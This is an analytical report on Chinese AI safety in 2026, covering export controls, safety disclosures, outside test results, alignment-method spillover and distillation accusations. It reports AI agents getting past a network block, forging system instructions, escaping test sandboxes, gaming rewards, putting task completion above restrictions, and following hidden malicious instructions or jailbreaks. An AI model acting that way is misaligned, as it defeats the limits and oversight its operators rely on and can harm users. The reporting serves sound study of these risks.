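On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the export-control list, 23 of them in AI. Fourteen would be banned from export and 26 would need a licence, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Companies had to begin registering exports of all 40 immediately, while the public consultation ran until 15 November.

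The ban would cover AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. It would also cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading abilities, could need a licence. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the size rule more narrowly, as applying to models trained on what Chinese regulators call "important data".

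The commerce ministry gave safety as its reason. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports the ministry's statement that AI able to write and modify malicious code by itself could threaten humanity's shared security if "non-state actors or malicious entities" acquired it. But the draft is also industrial policy, since the same list covers solar panels and gene therapy, which are unlikely to involve a risk of AI escaping human control.

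Technology already public through open-source release would be exempt, and open-source development abroad could get automatic licences. The size threshold is also a poor measure of danger. GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability caused alarm in August, has 320 billion parameters, less than a sixth of the limit. Only another criterion, such as the ban on offensive tools or a high world ranking, could cover it.

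### Why companies limited cyber abilities

In November 2026 the journalists Ding and Anderson reported that several leading Chinese developers had become more careful about offensive hacking.

| Company | Model | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | GLM-5.3, August | Reviewed security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before releasing the weights |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reduced offensive abilities |
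| Tencent | Hy4, November | Reduced cyber functions before release |
| Alibaba | Latest flagship Qwen | Reduced offensive abilities and withheld the weights |

Ding and Anderson link these steps to the draft export ban. The explanation fits Tencent best, since it released Hy4 within weeks of the draft, and it is plausible for Moonshot. But both companies had other reasons. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, said models would soon be able to do real harm with their cyber and biological skills. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute in August, which was bad publicity for a company with customers abroad.

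Two months before the draft, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, citing the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying a release of weights, as eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports.

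This is the best evidence so far that Zhipu's behaviour is moving towards what it promised in Seoul, though it is unknown whether the promise influenced the decision. The delay also required little sacrifice. Z.ai published the model's high hacking scores at launch, so the warning also advertised the model, and two weeks later anyone could download the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, make organisations register to use their most capable models for hacking, and that this restriction has no end date.

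Alibaba's decision to withhold its weights looks more commercial. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, leaders of Chinese labs described Alibaba's more closed approach as a business decision and said the government had not pressed them to close their models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these accounts with press reports that officials had already met big technology companies about restricting foreign access to the best models. Outsiders can't tell the two motives apart, because a company that keeps its weights can charge for every use of the model and also has less to fear from an export rule.

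Western alignment methods explain the least about how developers limit misuse of open-weight models. RLHF and DPO can train a model to refuse requests for malware, but once the weights are public, a user can fine-tune those refusals away. An open-weight developer therefore has more reason to weaken the ability itself, for example by filtering hacking material out of the training data, which doesn't depend on preference pairs or a constitution. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this filtering offers a good balance of cost and effect but can't eliminate the risk.

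Chinese companies more plausibly borrowed release practices from American labs, which had been restricting access to their strongest cyber models for months. Z.ai's delay was a shorter restriction of the same kind. Regulation, or the expectation of it, then seems to have made less cautious companies more careful.

### Safety as compliance

After conversations in Shanghai, Graylin and colleagues write that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Developers follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. Regulators are mainly concerned with information security and political content, and loss of control is "largely absent" from the labs' priorities.

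This fits the training reports well. Baichuan's largest safety gain over Llama 2 was on "sensitive topics", and DeepSeek's published filter rules forbid teaching people to get around network restrictions. It also fits the standard, which defines safety through 31 content risks and under which a company gets no credit for testing anything else. But the claim is an impression from private conversations at one conference, and Z.ai's delay a few weeks later went beyond any published rule.

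Several people at the conference replied that American chip controls are partly to blame. They argued that labs with little computing power have less to spare for testing and are more likely to take shortcuts, so the United States would sell China more chips if it really cared about safety. They have an obvious interest in that conclusion, since the labs also want the chips for training.

A shortage of chips could well discourage serious tests of hacking ability, because testers need many attempts and an agent may work for hours on each. It is less likely to discourage running a set of questions like DeepSeek's internal safety test, which takes almost no computing power compared with training a model. A shortage also would not stop a company from publishing the safety results it already has, and a lab with twice as many chips might use them to train a larger model instead of running more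 tests.

If compliance is what motivates these labs, the content of the rules matters more than the labs' access to alignment papers. Regulators first asked for politically acceptable answers, and developers built tests, labels and filters to produce them. The mandatory standard for AI agents could lead developers to build similar tools to address loss of control, provided that it requires tests a company can fail.

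## What Chinese developers publish about safety, and what outside tests find

Nine leading Chinese AI companies released 857 models between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, a California firm that sells research on chips and AI. In an October 2026 review, the firm looked for published safety results for each model. It found results for 31 models, or 3.6%, The Indian Express reports, and only nine of those had results by launch day. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably came with general statements about safety but no results.

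The review covers Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun, which are nearly all of the major Chinese frontier developers.

### What counted as a safety result

SemiAnalysis searched the model cards, launch notes and technical reports of 741 product models and 116 research models, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). It counted a model as having a safety result if the company had published a figure or a substantive conclusion about that model's harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It did not count statements that a model had gone through safety training, and it did not apply a parent model's result to its other sizes and versions.

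Counting each version separately lowers the percentage considerably. Alibaba's Qwen2 report gives refusal results for the largest chat model only, though the family has five sizes, so the smaller models would count as undisclosed. A company that tests one version of a model scores 100% if it publishes only that version, but 5% if it publishes 20. SemiAnalysis warns against using the percentages to rank companies on safety, because companies name and divide their releases differently.

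A safety result for one version of a model can be badly wrong for another. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a base model, but R1 proved far easier to jailbreak, and the smaller models that imitate R1 had no harmlessness training of their own.

The count also gives thin and thorough results equal weight. Qwen2's refusal rates, from an unstated number of prompts, would count as much as DeepSeek's long safety report on R1. DeepSeek published that report eight months after the model, so it would not qualify R1 as one of the nine releases with results at launch.

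SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers, so the 3.6% doesn't show how large the gap is between the two countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or system cards for some of their major launches, which suggests that they would do better. But American companies also release small models and minor variants, which the review did not count.

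The review also doesn't measure how much testing the Chinese companies do internally, because it covers only what they disclose publicly, as the Reuters reporter Baptista makes clear in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*. Many of them probably did test their models, since the national standard asks for thousands of test questions before a company offers a chatbot to the public. A company can show those results to officials without publishing them, and its model would then appear among the 813.

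According to Arab 48, DeepSeek says in a public document about its models that it runs safety evaluations and adversarial tests and uses specialised data to align the models with human values. These statements describe the company's practices but don't give results for any particular model.

More worryingly, SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities across cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, and this finding does not depend on how one counts versions. Z.ai published hacking scores for GLM-5.3, which cover only one of the three areas. Chinese law gives companies little reason to publish more. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan has explained that the country's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and rely mainly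 on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government.

### What companies admit about their agents

Chinese developers have been more forthcoming about agents that misbehave in training. Colville, of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, went through their 2026 technical papers to see what the companies would disclose after an accident like OpenAI's at Hugging Face. The institute is a partly government-funded think tank that is often critical of Beijing, but most of what he lists comes from the companies themselves.

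| Developer | What it has disclosed |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | An agent got around a block on network access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems |
| Z.ai and Xiaomi | Agents used the network access they had to look for answers outside the test |
| Moonshot | Early versions of Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its training systems |
| MiniMax | Models gamed their rewards in mathematical proofs and in chatbot training |

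DeepSeek looks worst in this table, but it also disclosed the most, so ranking the companies by the misbehaviour they report would favour those that disclose less. MiniMax has not said whether its agents ever tried to leave a sandbox. Moonshot has not mentioned that Kimi K3 tends to look for answers outside its sandbox, though outsiders quickly noticed. When the American start-up Frontier Security tested K3 in August in a sandbox that left some websites reachable, the model went straight to GitHub.

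None of the papers reports that an agent broke out of a properly secured sandbox or caused an incident in somebody else's systems. This is mildly reassuring at best, because Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American federal law has no comprehensive disclosure requirement either, and the public first heard about the attack on Hugging Face from the company itself. Colville worries that in China the victim might also report only to the authorities.

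Z.ai's experience shows how easily a developer can withdraw information it has published. The company published a ledger of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had identified, all of them already public according to Z.ai. It later took the ledger down, and its website now says that future findings will go through state vulnerability databases.

### Grades for the companies

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for restraint in developing advanced AI, grades companies twice a year on how responsibly they behave. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies, three of them Chinese. The table shows those three, plus Anthropic, which got the highest grade, and Elon Musk's xAI for comparison. The overall scores use the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0.

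| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | D- | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | F | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | D | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | D | B+ |
| **Overall** | **D- (0.88)** | **D- (0.87)** | **F (0.47)** | **F (0.65)** | **C+ (2.66)** |

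All three Chinese companies got their best grades in current harms, which includes several public benchmarks of model behavior. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher there than Meta, which got a D-, and the reviewers call Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than expected. All three failed risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of whether a model helps people do harm, and access for outside testers. Their models therefore look fairly ordinary on the standard tests, but the companies have shown very little about the severe risks.

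None of the three has published a safety framework. Z.ai has therefore broken the promise it made in Seoul, as the deadline passed more than a year before the institute stopped gathering evidence on 3 June 2026. The reviewers credit Z.ai with being more open than its Chinese peers and with making some useful preparations for incidents. But they harshly criticize its plan to follow government guidance on highly advanced AI, calling it "complete passivity".

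Chinese regulation has raised these grades somewhat. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) says that binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting, along with voluntary risk-management standards, give Chinese companies a stronger baseline than Western ones on some indicators. In July, its reviewers added that the Chinese grades result largely from those rules and only a little from the companies' own leadership on safety.

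The grades are judgements by seven experts, who saw the same evidence but chose their own weights and kept their individual marks confidential. The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba is therefore too small to be meaningful. The panel is not wholly Western, as one member, Yi Zeng, runs a safety organisation in Beijing. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing measure whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Z.ai answered the survey, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The evidence ends in early June, so the grades don't reflect Z.ai's decision to delay the weights of GLM-5.3.

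Even so, the index helps correct sweeping claims. By July, Z.ai and Alibaba both scored higher than xAI overall. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay urging China to pass a law at least as strong as California's SB 53, asserts that every frontier company in China has worse safety and transparency practices than xAI, which no longer held for those two companies. Mistral, in France, received the worst grade.

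### How well the models resist misuse

The best-known outside test of Chinese models is by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

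CAISI's jailbreak result closely matches what DeepSeek had published about itself. In DeepSeek's own test, the original R1 without a filter gave unsafe answers to 86% of jailbreak prompts. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China over AI, and White House policy directs it to look for Communist Party talking points in Chinese models. But bias is an unlikely explanation for its jailbreak figure, because DeepSeek got a similar one with different questions. The match also suggests that CAISI's figure describes the model without the filter on DeepSeek's own service, which had cut the rate to 4%.

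CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models, which it counts as a defect. A Chinese regulator might count some of the same answers as correct, because under the national standard, developers are supposed to avoid harming the country's image. This difference makes a single international safety score hard to imagine.

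Chinese state testers have also found weak protection. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) published risk ratings from safety tests of 15 models that write code: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek.

| Rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT anonymises most of its results, but only four models in the test got one of the two better ratings. Alibaba had nine Qwen models in the test, so at least five of them must have been rated medium or high risk.

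CAICT runs its benchmark with an industry alliance to get companies to take part. As a state body, it has little reason to embarrass the country's leading developers, so a bad rating from it deserves more weight than a good one.

According to ChinAI, companies registered themselves for the 2026 round, with tests in June and July and certificates afterwards. A company that expects to do badly can choose not to register.

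Other CAICT findings are consistent with this but hard to interpret. CAICT reports that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher under attack, or triple the starting rate. The summary gives neither the starting rate nor the model's name, and a rise from 2% to 6% would be a very different problem from a rise from 20% to 60%. In a joint test with Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, CAICT found that 6% of R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories. DeepSeek had also found that R1's visible reasoning was less safe than its final answers, but "sensitive" categories in a Chinese test can include politics as well as dangerous subjects such as poison.

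A separate CAICT test of 15 models measured hallucination, the tendency to make things up. All of them hallucinated more than 10% of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. These results are easy to confuse with the risk ratings. Jeff Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, first concluded that CAICT had narrowed its benchmark largely to hallucination, then corrected himself when he found the coding tests. In 2026 CAICT added frontier risks to the benchmark, Concordia AI reports.

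Concordia runs the broadest Chinese effort to track these risks over time. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests Chinese and Western models for risks in four areas and gives each model a risk index, which combines the model's capabilities with how well its safeguards hold. A model can therefore become riskier by this measure if it becomes more capable while its safeguards stay the same. Concordia also publishes a regular survey, *State of AI Safety in China*, most recently in July 2026.

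*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the platform's first results, from 2025. Over the preceding year, the highest index any model had reached rose in every area.

| Area | Rise in the highest risk index |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |
| Loss of control | 50% |

These are record highs, so a single reckless release can raise them even while most developers improve, which seems to be part of what happened. The index for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and later fell in cyber offence, while OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas.

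Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that by the first quarter of 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes in the tests may account for some of the increase. Concordia works on AI safety and benefits when people take the subject seriously, but it has no evident reason to favor American models over Chinese ones.

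Few other public bodies in China could check these results. Singer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that China's counterpart to the American and British institutes did not appear set up to test frontier models itself. International testing would help, but so far only a small group of countries takes part, according to a report co-led by Yi Zeng and described in AI Safety in China.

### Agents that ignore limits

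A chatbot that refuses to explain how to steal a password may still steal one when it works as an agent, if someone hides the instruction in a web page it reads. CAISI tested for this in simulated environments. Agents built on DeepSeek's updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that led them away from the user's task. The ratio alone doesn't show how often the agents failed, since it would be the same for rates of 12% and 1% as for 60% and 5%.

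DeepSeek's models seem to have become safer since R1. Global Times reports that Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, assessed version 4.1 in late 2026 and found it substantially safer than earlier DeepSeek models. It matched or came close to the leading closed models in several areas. Fangcun also saw the model prioritize finishing a task over following restrictions on how it could work.

This is encouraging, but the public evidence for it is weak. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, gives no scores and does not name the closed models. Fangcun also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, argues that a growing industry needs more third-party testers. Its chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, argues that developers need outside monitoring while a model runs, in addition to alignment during training. They may well be right, but their arguments also help Fangcun's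 business. Li added that the assessment had not found problems specific to DeepSeek, and that he wanted to draw attention to faults common to large models.

Results from a tracker launched by Gray Swan, an American AI security start-up, support him on that. The tracker has 17 benchmarks of how models behave as agents. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated for reward in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, and two Claude models did so in 4.1%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but so were open-weight models from Nvidia. Two closed American models also did badly, with xAI's Grok 4.7 cheating in 50.9% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

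The ranking changed when models were tested on hidden malicious instructions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and an open Nvidia model did worst, at 94.3%. Google thus had the best result on manipulation and one of the weaker results on cheating, though with different models. A developer's nationality predicts little here. Open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, and most leading Chinese models have open weights, so anyone comparing Chinese and American flagships can easily mistake a difference between open and closed models for one between countries.

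Gray Swan funds its public evaluations itself, iAfrica reports, but it also developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's results were poor, so it is hard to believe that Gray Swan favoured its partner.

### Why a score cannot be traced to a training method

Outside testers see only the finished system, so they can't tell from a low score alone whether the cause was poor preference labels, too little safety data, reasoning training that undid earlier caution, or the lack of a filter. Someone who tested R1 only through DeepSeek's chat service might have attributed a good result to the harmlessness reward when the filter was responsible.

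High scores are just as ambiguous. DeepSeek 4.1 may be safer than R1 because DeepSeek built better reward models, which would fit its reported use of written rubrics for V4. DeepSeek may also have used cleaner data or more safety examples. Fangcun's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, and even a better comparison that published all its scores couldn't.

Access to the methods also explains little of the difference between companies, because nearly everyone has them. Mistral used DPO to train a chat version of its Mixtral model, yet the company came last in the Future of Life Institute's index. Along with model behaviour, the index grades governance and disclosure, including whistleblower policies, which don't depend on how a model is trained.

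The testers' own budgets affect the scores too. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of working each time, and the attempts are independent. A tester who tries once will report a failure rate of 5%. One who tries 15 times will get through with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 0.54$$

and will report 54% for the same model. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so in practice later attempts may have better odds than early ones. A figure from CAISI and a figure from Gray Swan can't go side by side in a table, even when both describe jailbreaks or hidden instructions.

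Concordia found that misuse safeguards improved while loss-of-control safety did not. This could be because developers mostly used preference training to teach refusals, or because they added better filters, which stop a dangerous answer but do little about an agent that cheats on a programming task. Concordia's monitor covers models from many developers, including Western ones, and its results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

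Outsiders can run a better experiment when a developer publishes a base model's weights, as Alibaba often does. They can train two copies with DPO that differ only in whether their preference pairs include harmful requests, then run the same attacks on both. This would measure what DPO can do for that model, but not what Alibaba's own DPO did, because Alibaba's pairs are private.

The developers could settle that question with little effort. DeepSeek already tested R1's mathematics, programming and writing after every stage of training, so it had the intermediate versions. If it gave outside testers the versions from before and after the final stage, and a third trained the same way but without the harmlessness reward, the testers could measure that reward's effect.

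## Whether the gains depended on Western alignment papers

Capability spillover is a gain in what a rival's models can do that results from published safety research. To show that RLHF, DPO or Constitutional AI caused one in China, someone would have to establish four things:

1. Researchers published the method as safety research.
2. The method made models more capable.
3. Chinese developers would not soon have had it otherwise.
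4. Its effect was large beside other sources of progress.

A developer's statement that it used a method shows only that the method reached China. If Chinese developers would have had the method within months anyway, keeping the paper secret would have done little to slow them.

### Which of the papers were safety research

Constitutional AI best fits the description of an alignment method, since Anthropic designed it to make models less harmful. RLHF fits only partly. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano explains that he began working on it at OpenAI in 2017 because more ambitious ideas for controlling AI, such as having models debate each other, use the same techniques. By 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic were also presenting RLHF as a way to build a better product.

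DPO is the weakest example of a safety method that frontier companies could have withheld. The DPO paper presented it as a simpler way to train on preferences and did not measure harm. The method also came from Stanford, so a rule requiring frontier companies to withhold their safety research would not have covered it. Such a rule might have slowed DPO indirectly, because its derivation starts from the RLHF objective and one experiment used conversations that Anthropic had released. But OpenAI had published RLHF experiments on language models in 2019 and 2020, so the rule would have had to exist years before ChatGPT to have that effect. Extending it to universities would have meant restricting ordinary machine learning research, since nothing in DPO's mathematics marks it as a safety method.

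### What preference tests measure

The measured gains in capability are modest. Human judges preferred Zhipu's PPO model to its fine-tuned predecessor by 15 percentage points. In Alibaba's optimizer tests, DPO raised the small models' average benchmark scores by at most 1.1 points. No Chinese company has published the effect of Constitutional AI on any of its assistants.

A gain in people's preferences may not count as a gain in capability. To examine this question statistically, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. That combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capabilities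 score.

Next they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. With no ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety benchmark. Four of the differences are 1 and the other is 0, so $\rho$ is $1 - 24/120$, or 80%.

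In the table, a higher benchmark score always means safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | An AI judge rates its answers highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | People prefer its answers | 62.1% |
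| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists them | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for attacks | −86.0% |

For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. MT-Bench, which researchers often use to measure alignment, therefore tracks general ability about as closely as another ability test would. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined are closely tied to capability. A developer can raise its score on these by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

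Chinese developers mostly showed their alignment gains on AlignBench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The study did not include these tests, but like MT-Bench, they use an AI judge to grade open-ended answers. Higher scores on them are probably better evidence of a more useful assistant than of a safer one.

The correlations do not show that alignment training makes models more capable, because they compare models of very different sizes, and a large model tends to beat a small one on MT-Bench regardless of its alignment training. Alignment training can also raise a preference score without adding any knowledge. Zhipu's 32-billion-parameter model scored higher overall after DPO and after PPO, but its professional knowledge score fell both times.

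The negative rows support a different argument. If resistance to jailbreaks doesn't improve as models get more capable, a developer that wants it has to train for it, and alignment papers are one of the few places to learn how.

### Whether Chinese developers needed the papers

ChatGPT probably did more to spread RLHF in China than the InstructGPT paper, which described the method. OpenAI published the paper in early 2022, but the Chinese developers' accounts of their own RLHF systems date from 2023 or later, after ChatGPT's release. Zhipu's developers write that ChatGPT gave them a further reason to try the method. A rule against publishing the method would not have stopped developers from seeing that ChatGPT worked.

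The paper did help Chinese developers once they decided to imitate ChatGPT. It described the order of the stages, the loss function and the amount of human labelling required, which would have taken longer to work out from the product alone. But OpenAI's older papers on text summarization contained much of the same method, so the paper probably saved them months rather than years.

Christiano also estimated that RLHF had little effect on AI progress. He argued in January 2023 that the method had contributed little to AI companies' income up to then, because a model trained to imitate good answers performs almost as well. He expected RLHF to become more valuable, but thought that value also made it more certain that someone else would have developed it. He roughly guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by days. He also doubted that holding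 the method back would have helped, because he thought the public would have kept underrating language models and progress would have come more abruptly later.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on Christiano's post. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he estimated that ChatGPT had brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into the field. Christiano replied that the chat format and easy access mattered more, and that a version trained only on good example dialogues would have been received about as well.

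Habryka and Christiano narrowed their disagreement by expressing their estimates in terms of time. Habryka guessed that the world was investing $200–500 billion a year in AI, broadly defined, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, so his estimate for RLHF alone would be at least four to eight weeks.

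Neither man had data that could settle this, and their figures are for a product's effect on the whole world, not a paper's effect on China. But even the more worried of the two estimated the effect in months.

Zhipu's history partly supports Christiano's view of imitation. The company put its first ChatGLM online when it was only starting to work out RLHF, and its developers later credited fine-tuning with most of GLM-4's alignment. Habryka's best counterexample was the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023, which behaved so erratically that he thought it had no commercial future without RLHF. However, he was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. The chatbot also read web pages, where some users had planted text to provoke it.

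Chinese developers could more easily have done without the other two methods, DPO and Constitutional AI. Zhipu got almost the same score from PPO as from DPO, so a company without DPO could have reached similar quality at a higher cost. By 2023 researchers were widely using GPT-4 to grade answers, and even without Constitutional AI, someone at Alibaba or DeepSeek would probably soon have tried training on grades from an AI model.

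### Claude's answers as training data

A developer can also learn directly from a rival's model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

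| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, harmless replacements for politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same users. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

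These claims are specific, and Anthropic would risk embarrassment if they were false. But it published none of the underlying records, so outsiders have to take the figures largely on trust. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies, and it used the same announcement to argue for export controls on chips.

The DeepSeek campaign was by far the smallest, but it was the most closely connected to alignment methods. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, making Claude a reward model for reinforcement learning. The Constitutional AI paper explains how to train a model on an AI judge's verdicts, but a developer still needs a good judge. In DeepSeek's own published tests, Claude was better than DeepSeek-V3 at picking the safer of two answers, even when V3's choice was decided by six votes. A company that knows the method and has access to Claude could get better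 labels than its own model can produce.

We don't know how many of the 150,000 exchanges were grading tasks. If they all were, and each gave one comparison, they would equal about two thirds of the human comparisons Zhipu collected for ChatGLM. That would be a useful amount of preference data, but far too little to explain DeepSeek's general abilities.

Claude's judgements could in principle pass some of Anthropic's safety preferences to DeepSeek's models, but only if the answers it graded included responses to harmful requests. The only content-related purpose Anthropic describes is political. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude write alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to censor those topics by steering conversations elsewhere.

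Anthropic also argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. That seems right for campaigns aimed at coding and tool use, because a student model learns to imitate its training examples, and a million programming exchanges will contain very few refusals to help with a weapon.

Developers can use distillation and published methods together. In a February 2026 letter to a congressional committee, OpenAI described Chinese pipelines that combine synthetic data and heavy data cleaning with "reinforcement-style preference optimisation", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. A developer could, for example, use an American model's answers as the preferred responses in its DPO pairs.

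### Replies and later accusations

None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Moonshot later told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model had improved because of architectural changes, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Computer Weekly notes that critics accuse American developers of hypocrisy because those developers have faced widespread accusations of training on others' work without permission.

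In a letter of 10 June to the US senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, Anthropic alleged that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had generated 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 25,000 accounts, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Lawfare reports that the campaign lasted from 22 April to 5 June, so in about six weeks it produced more exchanges than the three earlier campaigns combined. In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of distilling Claude. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a second-hand summary, puts one Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges.

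The US government has sided with Anthropic. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a September 2026 advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

That conclusion goes further than the evidence in the advisory. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek may have used it for later versions of these models, but the advisory doesn't distinguish between versions. We therefore can't determine from it how much distillation contributed to the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous.

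Chinese documents provide better evidence that the practice is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The documents describe firms and universities using American models, including OpenAI's, to make training data for Qwen and other systems. The people who wrote them had no reason to exaggerate. However, the documents mostly concern smaller models, not the companies' flagships.

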